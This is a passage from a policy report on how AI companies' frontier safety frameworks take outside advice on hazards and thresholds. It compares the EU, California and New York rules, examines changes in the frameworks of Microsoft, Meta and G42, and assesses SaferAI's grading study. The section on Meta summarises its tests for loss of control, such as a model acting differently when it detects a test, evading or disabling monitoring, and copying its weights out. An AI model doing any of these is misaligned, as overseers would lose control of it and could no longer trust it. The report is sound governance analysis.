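**Canada** has an AI safety institute that could advise Cohere, the only Canadian signatory. In the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the two governments agreed to share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards. This should make the Canadian institute a better-informed adviser. Cohere's framework thanks two civil society organisations but no part of the Canadian government. Officials with access to intelligence on biological weapons could have tested Cohere's argument for leaving such weapons out of its framework.

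**France** had the best opportunity to press a signatory and appears not to have used it. It hosted the summit at which frameworks were due, and Mistral AI, the only French signatory, had not published one. The summit programme did not include company follow-up, so Mistral AI did not have to explain the missing framework there. The government and the company may have discussed thresholds privately, but without a published framework, readers cannot trace any effect of such talks.

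**The United Arab Emirates** raises a different problem because its government has close ties to both of its signatories. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, and G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser. The UAE still counts as their home government under the definition, but consulting an owner or a chairman is closer to deciding internally than to getting outside advice, and it does little to reassure anyone who doubts the developer's judgement. Both signatories would have a stronger case if they named an adviser without such ties.

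**China** took part in the ministers' discussions (MLex, 2024) but did not join their agreement. The commitment to consult trusted actors still applies to the three Chinese signatories, and they can still consult their government. China regulates AI services extensively, so officials have probably given these companies many instructions. Without published frameworks, readers cannot tell whether any of these concern severe risks.

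**The United States** has announced testing agreements with five of the eleven US signatories: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements provide no channel to the government for the other six (Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta and Nvidia), though these companies may have other contacts there.

### What the law now requires

Since 2025, legislators and regulators have affected frameworks more visibly than government advisers have. The most important rules are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

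The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the code of practice is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they are doing so. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

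That chapter requires each company to assess the four named risks in the table below and to look for others. When looking for other risks, companies must consider information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and from its scientific panel. The AI Office can also endorse other sources, and the code gives the international network of institutes as an example. An institute in Canada or South Korea could therefore draw attention to a new hazard, and a company that had signed the code would have to consider the warning.

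Each company sets its own thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. It must define measurable tiers, include at least one that its model has not yet reached, and justify them. The code also specifies some of the hazards a company must consider, whereas Commitment II lets developers choose the hazards and asks for outside help in setting thresholds.

The code requires a company's framework to state whether input from external actors, including governments, influences its decisions to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, and if so by what process. This duty covers decisions made after an assessment and does not require the company to say who helped define the tiers. A company may also answer that outsiders have no influence. The public may not see the answer, because the AI Office receives the full framework but the company need publish only a summary, and only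 where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company's framework must cover thresholds and explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It must also explain how the company incorporates standards and industry best practice. A company could comply by describing the outsiders who test its models without mentioning anyone who advised on its thresholds.

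New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from California's mainly in supervision. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers, who must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

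| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers it names | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Much the same as California's |
| Who sets thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
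| Outside role that a framework must describe | Influence on decisions to go ahead with a model | Third parties' assessments of risks and safeguards | Much the same as California's |

None of the three rules therefore requires a company to say who helped it set its thresholds, which is the question commitment II raises. A signatory can comply with all of them and still leave readers unable to judge whether it kept that commitment.

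Enforcement may also discourage developers from publishing exact thresholds. A company that missed its own numerical limit under a purely voluntary framework risked embarrassment, but in California it may now face a penalty, so vaguer wording is safer. xAI removed its numerical thresholds in the first half of 2026, after California's law took effect, but this is weak evidence because xAI had kept them in the version it wrote to comply with the law. If the incentive is real, outside advisers matter more, because someone other than the company's lawyers should be asking for precise thresholds.

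### Can a rule count as input?

Arguably, developers that follow these rules have taken outside input in its strongest form, because the rules come from public authorities, which have a better claim than any consultancy to decide how much danger society should bear. Experts also helped write them. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the EU's code, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the independent chairs. xAI lowered its figure for catastrophic harm from 100 deaths to California's 50, a more definite change than any that a signatory has attributed to an adviser.

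But California's figure of 50 deaths differs from input because a company bound by the law cannot reject it for the law's purposes. The legislators were also writing for every large developer. They did not examine xAI's draft thresholds or tell the company whether 1 in 20 was a sensible limit for answers to restricted questions.

Treating rules as input would also make the promise meaningless, because any company doing business in California or the EU would keep it just by obeying the law, without speaking to anyone. Neither California nor the EU is a home government, so their rules would not satisfy the part about home governments anyway.

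A practical test of whether a government has set a rule is whether the developer could have refused it. By that test, the four risks in the EU's code are rules for a company that has signed it, and California's definition of catastrophic risk is a rule for a company that the law covers. If a company that the law doesn't cover adopted its figure of 50 deaths because it found the reasoning persuasive, it would be using the law as it might use published research. That would be sensible, but it would not involve consultation.

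Regulators can also give input on thresholds. Suppose the AI Office reads a company's framework and suggests that its tier for cyberattacks should cover less skilled attackers. Because the company is free to disagree, this is advice, and it would count under commitment II if it came early enough to affect the next version. But a company may treat a suggestion as an order when the adviser can also impose fines, as the Commission has been able to do under these parts of the AI Act since August 2026.

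An assessor should therefore record legally required changes separately from changes that followed advice. Harmful manipulation, which OpenAI and xAI listed in frameworks that draw on the EU's code, should be recorded as "required by a rule" unless the company also names someone who advised it. This avoids crediting the developer for a regulator's decision, while still recording that the hazard list grew because of someone outside the company.

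## Telling an added hazard from an adjusted threshold: Microsoft, Meta and G42

To separate changes that a law required from changes that followed advice, an assessor has to work out why a developer altered its hazard list. Microsoft, Meta and G42 are good cases because each links outside experts to the choice of hazards, not only to testing. Microsoft and Meta have since added hazards, but neither credits an outsider with an addition. G42 names two organisations that helped with its first framework, so there is no earlier list to compare it with to see what they changed.

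### Four steps for attributing a change

An assessor can take the same four steps with any framework:

1. Compare the hazard lists in consecutive versions, then compare the thresholds separately.
2. Find the developer's reason for each change, which may be in a change log, a launch post or the passage about the hazard.
3. Look for an outside party that the developer connects to that particular change, or that claims the connection itself.
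4. Consider other causes, mainly new law, imitation of competitors and the developer's own research.

A hazard that appears under a new heading may have been partly covered in an earlier version of the framework. Meta's first framework had no hazard called loss of control, but it did mention automated AI research as a capability that might help to enhance a model's other abilities. Meta later placed that capability under a new heading, loss of control. Whether a change counts as an addition also depends on the level of detail. Meta widened one of its biological weapons scenarios to include chemical weapons, which is an addition in a count of scenarios but not in a count of broad hazards. The comparisons below use broad hazards.

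A developer may also add a hazard without setting a threshold for it. In that case, the developer has committed to watch for the danger but has not said when it would act.

Developers tend to explain a new version as a whole and thank their advisers in general terms, so readers can't tell who proposed a given hazard. To show this, a developer would have to credit someone for that specific change.

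For the fourth step, an assessor can use dates, wording and legal coverage. A law is a likely cause if it names the hazard, applies to the company and came shortly before the change. The case is stronger if companies the law doesn't cover did not make the same change. Imitation is likely if a competitor already tracked the hazard in similar words. Causes can also combine. For example, a law might prompt a company to ask experts about a danger it must now assess, and the experts might then shape the threshold. Even when an assessor finds another cause, outsiders may have had influence that the public record doesn't show.

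This procedure can lead to three findings, each harder to establish than the last: the developer has a process through which outsiders could propose a hazard, it has added a hazard, or it has added one that a reader can trace to an outsider. Only the third shows that outside advice changed what the developer watches for.

All three companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework (2025), and G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework. OpenAI has a separate document with the same title as Microsoft's. Microsoft replaced its framework in February 2026 with a new *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and Meta followed in April with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The five documents answer the five questions as follows.

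| Framework | Outside input? | Source | Step it reached | Advice or resulting change reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes | Unnamed experts | Choice of hazards | No |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Yes | Unnamed experts; Frontier Model Forum | Choice of hazards; threat modelling | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes | Unnamed experts and governments | Threat modelling, including the choice of hazards | No |
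| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Unnamed experts and governments | Threat modelling, including the choice of hazards; tests of safeguards | No |
| G42, February 2025 | Yes | METR, SaferAI | Choice of hazards; governance; safeguards | No |

### Microsoft: from three hazards to five

In 2025 Microsoft tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, by which it meant a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. The company wrote that in drawing up the list "we have benefited from the advice of both internal and external experts". In 2026 it added loss of control, which covers models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down, and harmful manipulation, which covers models that can strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. It left the sentence about experts unchanged.

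That sentence is the only direct link between outsiders and the list, and it is weak evidence about the additions. Microsoft first wrote it about three hazards. A year later, Microsoft would have had no reason to delete the sentence, whether the experts had proposed the two new hazards, argued against them or never discussed them.

The 2026 framework does give outsiders a clearer way to propose hazards. In 2025 Microsoft said only that it kept studying emerging risks and would revisit its list frequently. It now names its methods, which include conversations with external experts, literature reviews, monitoring of incidents and open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers without working from a fixed list. Microsoft assesses how severe and how likely each new risk is. Risks that do not threaten national security or public safety on a large scale go to the company's broader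 AI governance programme.

Microsoft also uses external experts in its threat modelling. For each tracked hazard, they inform its account of who might cause the harm, which scenarios matter most and which technical obstacles stand in the way. Microsoft uses those obstacles to rule out some scenarios early and to decide what to test. In December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had criticised the first version for showing no sign of threat modelling and for not justifying its choice of hazards. Microsoft added the new passage two months later. It does not mention the critics, and the same update responded to several new laws, so it is unclear whether the criticism prompted the change.

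#### What the change log explains

In its change log, Microsoft describes the 2026 version as a "one year update following finalization of" the EU's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and California's law on frontier AI. It then lists the changes, starting with the two new hazards.

"Following" could mean only "after", but Microsoft gives regulation as the reason for two other changes on the same list. It changed how often it updates the framework "to align with regulatory obligations", and it matched the framework's scope to that of the regulations. It attributes a change in the timing of repeated assessments to emerging industry standards. It gives no separate reason for adding the hazards, so the reference to the three laws is the only explanation available.

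The choice of hazards also suggests that the EU's code prompted the additions. Microsoft already tracked two of the four risks that the code names, and it added the other two. It had signed the code by August 2025. The Californian and New York laws mention models that evade control, but they don't mention manipulation, so alone they could explain only one of the additions.

Manipulation also fits poorly with Microsoft's stated purpose for the framework. In both versions, the company leaves risks that depend heavily on culture and use to its broader programme. Its 2026 passage on manipulation says that risks of persuasion "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts", and notes that Microsoft already bans manipulative uses of its services. By that reasoning, manipulation could have stayed in the broader programme. But Microsoft had signed a code requiring it to assess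 this risk, which gave it a good reason to move manipulation into the framework.

#### Industry practice as a rival explanation

Section 6 of the 2026 framework, on collaboration, suggests imitation as another possible cause. In it, Microsoft says it will explain how it is aligning the framework with standards and best practices, including those based on industry consensus. It also says it contributes to and learns from the Frontier Model Forum's publications, citing one example, the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Neither statement was in the 2025 version, although that version already named the forum as a partner.

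According to the forum's report, the risks that warrant special governance are those with large-scale harm, a credible pathway to that harm, and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible. Loss of control fits that description fairly well. Manipulation fits less well because its effects may build up over many conversations, so the EU's code is a better explanation for that addition than the forum's reasoning. Microsoft may also have copied Google DeepMind, which had added manipulation five months earlier. Even then, the code could have prompted both changes.

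Little in Section 6 suggests that independent experts proposed either hazard. Microsoft stresses the value of learning from specialists in measurement, chemistry and biology, and from people who manage the risks of other complex technologies. Chemists and biologists can help with CBRN weapons, but Microsoft does not mention psychologists, who might have advised on manipulation, or specialists in keeping AI systems under control.

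Microsoft's own research is less likely to have led it to add the two hazards. The company says it is studying how to test for them before deployment, but it presents this as work to do now that they are on the list.

Law is therefore the most likely cause of both additions. Under the rule for recording legal requirements, manipulation should be listed as "required by a rule". Loss of control should be listed the same way, unless Microsoft names someone who advised it to include that hazard.

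#### Two hazards without thresholds

Microsoft rates a model low, medium, high or critical on each of its three original hazards. For example, a model reaches "high" for CBRN weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific or technical education who is trying to develop and deliver a known threat. A high or critical rating leads to further review and stronger safeguards.

The new hazards have no such levels. Microsoft says it is still working on "appropriate risk acceptance criteria" for each. Until it finishes, testers could find that a model is extremely manipulative and have no level to assign it. Microsoft can still act through its broader programme, but its framework does not define the point at which the danger would be intolerable, which Microsoft agreed to do under commitment II.

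Microsoft has yet to set two thresholds, which gives it a clear opportunity to take outside advice. It could publish drafts, name the people it consults and report what they said. Section 6 refers to countries needing better methods to "meaningfully calibrate risk thresholds", which implies that Microsoft expects governments to take part in that work, but the company does not report having asked any government about its own thresholds.

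Microsoft made two additions in the year between versions but left the thresholds for the original hazards unchanged. The wording for CBRN weapons, cyber operations and autonomy is the same in both versions at every level.

### Meta: workshops and the tests a new hazard must pass

Meta describes a more detailed process than Microsoft does for adding new hazards to its framework. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as small groups with limited skills obtaining known biological or chemical weapons. It then works out "threat scenarios" that could lead to that outcome and the abilities a model would need to contribute, such as explaining technical information to non-experts. Finally, it tests models for those abilities.

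To find outcomes it has missed, Meta holds workshops with experts, "including external subject matter experts where relevant". If a workshop identifies a new outcome or scenario, Meta designs tests for it, again consulting outsiders where relevant. Both versions describe this process, which explicitly allows an outsider's suggestion to be added as a new hazard. However, "where relevant" would also allow Meta to hold a workshop with only its own staff.

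In a footnote to version 2, Meta writes that for some catastrophic risks, this work "will necessarily include working with government officials", because they have the knowledge needed for a proper assessment. This is firmer than commitment II, which mentions home governments only "as appropriate", and the footnote applies to finding hazards as well as setting thresholds. But Meta does not name the risks or the governments, or report that any official has attended a workshop. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, but in its passage on nuclear risk Meta promises only to keep talking to "threat modeling experts".

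#### How the four criteria work

A hazard proposed at a workshop must still meet four criteria before Meta will include it. It has to satisfy all of them.

| Criterion | What Meta requires | A proposal that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate | A danger that experts take seriously but cannot yet simulate |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | A fraud that ruins a few hundred people |
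| Net new | An outcome that people cannot already bring about at that scale, with those skills or at that cost | An attack that criminals already carry out just as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Effects that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can undo | A slow decline in public trust that institutions could partly repair |

Suppose a specialist in election interference at a workshop proposes that Meta track manipulation, such as a model gradually persuading millions of people to distrust accurate election results. Meta could agree that the danger is serious and still leave it out, because the harm would build up slowly and a government might be able to repair some of it. Meta accepts in version 2 that some catastrophic harms will fail its criteria for these reasons, and says it deals with them through other safety processes.

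Like OpenAI's criteria, Meta's keep untestable dangers off the list. They also make Meta's reasons for leaving something out easier to predict. But because Meta wrote the criteria, an outsider's advice can affect the list only within limits the company has set. Someone who objects to those limits, for example because slow harms can be as bad as sudden ones, would need to get the criteria changed before proposing a hazard.

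Meta did change one of them in version 2. Previously, an outcome was net new if nobody could achieve it with "existing tools and resources". Read literally, this included AI models already on the market, so if another company's model had made an attack possible, Meta could have treated the attack as nothing new and dropped it from the list. Meta closed that gap by comparing each outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

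This change could keep more hazards on the list than any single addition, but Meta does not mention it in its change log or credit anyone with suggesting it. Meta also still uses the old baseline in its definition of uplift studies, which compare a model's users with people who can use existing AI models. A model could therefore do little better than existing models in such a study and still help cause an outcome that qualifies as net new.

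#### Loss of control

Version 1.1 covered two hazards, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Version 2 adds loss of control, which it divides into two outcomes. In the first, Meta loses the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because AI speeds up research so much that testing cannot keep up, or because a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In the second, Meta loses the ability to monitor a model in operation, because the model disables the monitoring or learns to hide from it.

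Meta first tests for fairly simple abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or pursuing a side task while completing a main task with a competing objective. If a model has any of these abilities, Meta then tests it on harder, more realistic tasks, such as identifying a monitoring system and getting around it undetected.

Meta had to adapt its method to include this hazard. For cyber and biological risks, it starts from a harmful event, such as an attack with large-scale casualties. For loss of control, it starts from the failure of a safeguard and assumes catastrophe would eventually follow. Meta says many of the possible harms, and their timing, may not be reasonably foreseeable. Under a strict reading of the criteria, such a hazard would be hard to classify as either plausible or instantaneous.

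Meta's justification is that people can identify and measure the failures even if they cannot predict the resulting harm. This is sensible, but it also shows that Meta can interpret its criteria flexibly when it thinks a hazard is important. The election specialist could reasonably ask Meta to do the same for persuasion, by tracking a model's measurable power to change beliefs and assuming that serious harm would follow. Meta has not committed to being equally flexible with outsiders' proposals.

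#### Who or what prompted the addition

Meta promises to record a justification in the change log when it updates the framework. The log's entry for loss of control records the addition but gives no reason for it. In the section on the hazard, Meta says it identified the two outcomes "on the basis of internal research and threat modeling", which found that many routes to losing control pass through the same few safeguards.

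This is the clearest explanation any of the three companies gives for adding a hazard, and in it Meta credits its own work. Outsiders may still have contributed, because Meta sometimes invites them to its threat modelling exercises. The explanation also covers how Meta chose the two outcomes better than why it took up the subject at all. Meta may have had at least three other reasons for taking it up.

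Outside critics had asked for broader coverage. The Center for AI Policy complained of "concerning omissions and ambiguities" in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published three days after the first version appeared. That December, Stelling and colleagues listed the omission of loss of control among the framework's weaknesses, but praised Meta's willingness to consider entirely new kinds of risk. Meta doesn't acknowledge either critique, though it may have read them.

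Competitors had moved before Meta, with Google DeepMind covering AI systems that undermine human control since February 2025. One of Meta's harder tests is whether a model causes AI progress to accelerate substantially from historical rates, which closely resembles the threshold Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025. Meta may have borrowed the idea, but it improved on it by saying how to measure the acceleration. Models would have to reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, within six months of each benchmark's release.

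California's act, which names models evading control, had also taken effect three months before version 2. Meta's framework now reflects the act in other ways. It uses the act's figure for computing power, 10^26 operations, to help define a frontier model. Meta also promises to protect employees who report dangers and to regularly assess the risks from models it uses internally. Stelling and colleagues note that the act requires frameworks to cover the risks from internal use. But Meta's change log, unlike Microsoft's, does not mention any law.

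Comparing the two companies gives the legal explanation some further support. Microsoft, which signed the EU's code, added both loss of control and manipulation, while Meta, which declined to sign, added only loss of control, the one of the two that California's law also names. This is what one would expect if each company matched its list to the rules it had accepted or had to obey. But two companies are a small sample, and Meta's criteria would have made manipulation hard to include anyway.

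These explanations are all consistent with Meta's own. A company can start researching a danger because a law is coming, then truthfully say that it based the new section on its research. The entry should read "credited to internal research" and note that a law may have prompted the research and that no outside adviser can be traced.

#### Dangers that Meta holds back

Version 2 also lists "emerging" dangers that Meta thinks might be catastrophic but does not yet track, because methods for testing them are too new. These dangers include radiological and nuclear weapons and "physical autonomy", such as a model directing swarms of drones to injure people. Meta argues that the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is obtaining the materials, not the expert knowledge that a model could supply.

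This group also includes some forms of loss of control, such as a model copying its own weights to somewhere beyond Meta's reach. When the ministers at Seoul described severe risks in 2024, they gave a similar example of a model copying itself without permission. Two years later, Meta tracks models that evade monitoring but is still deciding how to assess models that escape.

An intermediate group like this could help outside advisers, because an expert whose proposal fails for lack of a test can see that Meta is considering it and work on the missing test. Meta credits no outsider with any of the entries, so readers would learn more if it said where each one came from.

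#### Thresholds that moved

Unlike Microsoft, Meta also adjusted the thresholds for its existing hazards. In 2025, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario could not happen without that particular model. Under version 2, more models could reach it, because it can be enough that a model's continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning be a material factor in it.

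Meta changed the short description of its response to a critical rating from "Stop" to the milder "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because the 2025 version already allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards.

Meta also changed its cyber scenarios. The first used to involve breaking into a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection. Now the target needs only typical security for its kind, so a less capable attacker could qualify, but the attack must also lead to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The lower security requirement makes the threshold stricter, and the added harm requirement may make it looser. Meta does not explain the balance or say who advised on it.

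An outside organisation may have influenced one of the new numbers. If a model is above the lowest level of risk for chemical and biological weapons, Meta wants strong evidence of reliable refusals before releasing it. For example, the model would have to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and at least 40% when users try typical methods of getting around the safeguards. Meta says it developed its refusal tests "in collaboration with external experts".

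As with xAI, whoever writes the questions affects how hard the limit is to meet. This is the closest either of Meta's frameworks comes to outside calibration. Meta does not say whether SecureBio helped choose the 80% or 40% figure.

### G42: named advisers and a first list

On its website, G42 says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a research organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The framework sets thresholds for two hazards, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible future additions.

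Accounts of the two organisations' role differ in emphasis. G42's press release says that their insights "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies", which suggests they influenced who makes decisions and which safeguards apply. In two other accounts, outsiders helped choose the hazards. Citing the document, Cabral (2025) reports in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework* that G42 began with an internal risk analysis and took input from external AI safety experts to identify potentially dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues write that named collaborators "helped refine focused risk domains".

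These accounts are compatible, since the same advisers could have worked on the list, the safeguards and the governance. The evidence that they helped with the list is fairly good. Stelling and her co-authors did their study at SaferAI and disclose that it helped write G42's framework, so they were in a position to know. This also gave them an interest in presenting SaferAI's contribution favourably, and they count the named collaborators among the framework's strengths. Cabral's account reduces that concern because it draws on the framework itself, though he does not name the experts.

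SaferAI's disclosure also counts as confirmation from the adviser that it took part, but SaferAI has not published what it recommended.

None of these accounts connects METR or SaferAI to the level of a threshold. G42 answers the second question better than Microsoft or Meta, and it seems to have taken advice on its hazards. But it has not reported taking advice on its thresholds, which is what commitment II covers. Stelling and colleagues say that G42's thresholds lack precision, so either the advisers did not work on them or the thresholds still needed much more work afterwards.

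#### What "refine" could mean

The word "refine" suggests that G42 already had some hazards in mind. The advisers might have persuaded it to add one, drop one or define one more clearly. Because this was G42's first framework, an assessor has no earlier version to compare it with and cannot tell which happened.

The two possible future additions are just as ambiguous. METR has long worked on autonomous AI, so it may have urged G42 to include autonomy, and G42 may have agreed only to consider it later. Or G42 may have wanted a longer list, and the advisers may have recommended starting with only the hazards it could test. Even G42's own publications leave the status of autonomy unclear. G42 says in its press release that the framework has thresholds to assess "autonomous decision-making risks", but its website lists autonomy only as a potential addition.

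The length of the list affects when G42 must strengthen its safeguards. When a model reaches either the biological or the cyber threshold, G42 requires a second level of safeguards, which must stop a determined user from reliably obtaining advice on CBRN weapons or automating powerful cyberattacks and misinformation campaigns. These safeguards cover more dangers than the thresholds do. If a model became dangerous in chemistry or persuasion before it reached either threshold, the framework would not require the safeguards, even though they are designed for those dangers. An adviser who argued for adding hazards to the list would therefore have been asking G42 to use safeguards it had already planned.

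#### Other possible causes

Law is unlikely to explain G42's list. The company published its framework in February 2025, five months before the EU's code and almost a year before California's act took effect. The framework also omits two risks that the code later named, loss of control and manipulation.

Imitation is more plausible. G42 says it built on industry best practices, and biological and cyber risks were already common choices. It may even have learned of those choices through its advisers, because METR compares developers' frameworks and had also commented on Amazon's. A company that asks METR what to track will probably hear what other companies track. That can be good advice, but it makes an adviser's independent judgement hard to separate from its knowledge of common practice.

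G42 plans to seek narrower outside advice in future. According to the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, it will seek expert advice "as deemed appropriate" on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, G42 will define a more advanced threshold. That would be a good time to consult METR and SaferAI again and report their advice, and readers could then compare the result with the existing framework.

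### An open process, an addition and a traceable addition

| Developer | Could outsiders propose hazards? | Hazards added after the first version | Likeliest cause of the additions | Addition traceable to an outside adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, in conversations with experts | Loss of control, harmful manipulation | New law, especially the EU's code | No |
| Meta | Yes, at workshops | Loss of control | Internal research, possibly prompted by law | No |
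| G42 | Yes, while it wrote the first version | None established | Not applicable | No, though it names its advisers |

Microsoft's hazard list grew while its account of outside advice stayed the same. An assessor who saw only the 2026 version could easily conclude that experts had recommended all five hazards. The 2025 version and the change log make that conclusion much less likely.

Meta invites experts to workshops to find new hazards. It has added one hazard, but it credits the discovery to its own research and does not connect it to the workshops. Meta could show whether the workshops contributed by publishing a short record of each one, listing the outcomes that participants proposed and the criterion that each rejected proposal failed. It could describe most proposals in a phrase without helping anyone carry them out.

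Of the three companies, only G42 has named advisers. To find out whether the advisers added a hazard, an assessor would need to see the list of hazards from before they commented. G42, METR or SaferAI could answer the question by releasing that draft or saying which hazards were on it.

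## Grading the signatories and checking the grades

SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, has also graded the frameworks of all twelve developers that published one. Eleven of the twelve scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about acceptable risk. This criterion is narrower than commitment II, so a score of 0% doesn't by itself show that a developer broke the commitment. Answers to the five questions vary more. All twelve developers have reported or promised some outside input, and six have named most of those who gave it, but none has both named an adviser and said what that adviser recommended.

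### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues judged each framework against 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in total. They took the criteria from a risk management framework that three of them had helped write, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (mainly through security and safeguards), and governance.

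Each score takes one of seven values. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partially and 50% if it covers it moderately well. The top values are 75%, 90% and 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

One researcher initially scored three of the groups, and a second did the same for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The study prints the reasoning behind each score, with any relevant quotations and suggested improvements, so readers can check the evidence for any grade they disagree with.

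Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding, and a company that matched the highest score any company earned on each criterion would reach only 54%.

These totals show very little about outside advice, because the criteria that concern it have low weights. The last column below is calculated by multiplying the study's weights.

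| What the criterion asks for | Scores above 0% | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation or regulators' guidance on risk tolerance | Google DeepMind 10% | 0.9% |
| A search by outsiders for unknown risks before deployment | Amazon 10% | 1.5% |
| The same search by the company's own staff | Amazon, G42, Nvidia 10% | 3.5% |
| Outside validation of risk models | Anthropic, G42, xAI 50%; Amazon, Meta, OpenAI 25%; Microsoft 10% | 2.0% |
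| Outside vetting of evaluation methods | G42, Magic 25%; Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI 10% | 0.8% |

A company could therefore run an exemplary public consultation on risk tolerance and gain less than one percentage point overall.

### What the scores on guidance measure

Risk tolerance is the most harm a company will accept. The study's example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A threshold is usually a sign that a model may be about to exceed that tolerance, such as an ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Biologists could help a company write such a threshold without anyone having discussed its risk tolerance. Commitment II concerns thresholds, so a company could score 0% on this criterion and still have kept the commitment.

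The criterion is also demanding. It calls for a structured process for seeking public input into risk tolerance, and for conditions under which a regulator's input is required. No company had stated both how severe and how likely a harm it would accept, so the public also had little to comment on.

Stelling and colleagues found no relevant passage on guidance in Amazon's framework and gave the company 0%. But Amazon promises in the framework to work with governments and experts so that its thresholds keep up with new threats. They quote that promise under outside validation of risk models, where Amazon received 25%.

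Google DeepMind was the only developer to score above zero on guidance, for drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums when setting its thresholds. A strict marker would also have given it 0%, because neither source is public consultation or advice from a regulator.

Meta's score of 0% is harder to judge. Its framework mentions engaging with governments, but only as part of threat modelling, and sets no conditions under which Meta must consult a regulator about risk tolerance, so the score is defensible on the criterion's wording. It fits less well with the rest of the study, which treats Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes as its risk tolerance and gives Meta 75% for defining that tolerance qualitatively, the highest score of any company on that criterion. Meta looks for such outcomes in workshops that can include outside experts, so on the study's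 reading, outsiders can help set Meta's risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for weaker evidence, and Meta deserved at least as much, though the change would add less than a tenth of a point to its total.

### What the scores on new hazards measure

Nine companies scored 0% on identifying unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less. The criterion covers open-ended red teaming before deployment, meaning a search for dangers the company has not already listed. Anthropic received 0% because its policy described no such search, by its own staff or by outsiders. Amazon received 10% for writing that its internal and external testers were critical in "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Amazon recognised that testers might find a new kind of hazard but did not commit to looking for one.

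Meta also scored 0% here, despite its workshops, because the study counts them under monitoring for novel risks after deployment. There, Meta received 50% for its process and 75% for its readiness to add the risks it finds. The near-zero scores therefore mean that no company had clearly promised to search for unlisted hazards before releasing a model, not that every company lacks a way to add them.

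### How far to trust the study

Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, and warn that a company with strong internal practices but sparse documents will score badly. A score of 0% on guidance therefore means "not reported", as it does in the five questions.

Several scores are also out of date. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and its revised text mentions version 3.0 but doesn't rescore it. Microsoft has since added open-ended red teaming and conversations with external experts to its framework, which should raise its score on unknown risks above 0%. Meta now writes that assessing some catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials. The study also mixes versions of Google DeepMind's framework. Its summary praises the company for three named councils that oversee risk, but its discussion section says version 3.0 removed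 their names.

SaferAI's work for G42 is a more serious concern. G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and scored 90% for external audits. The paper discloses the connection where it matters most, including beside G42's results. The work could have raised G42's score even without favouritism, because SaferAI has firm views on what a framework should contain and would naturally have given G42 the same advice that it later used as a marking scheme. The scores on outside guidance show no sign of special treatment, since G42 got 0% like almost everyone else. G42's high marks on governance are worth checking against the quoted passages or the marks of a grader with no connection to the company.

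### Other report cards

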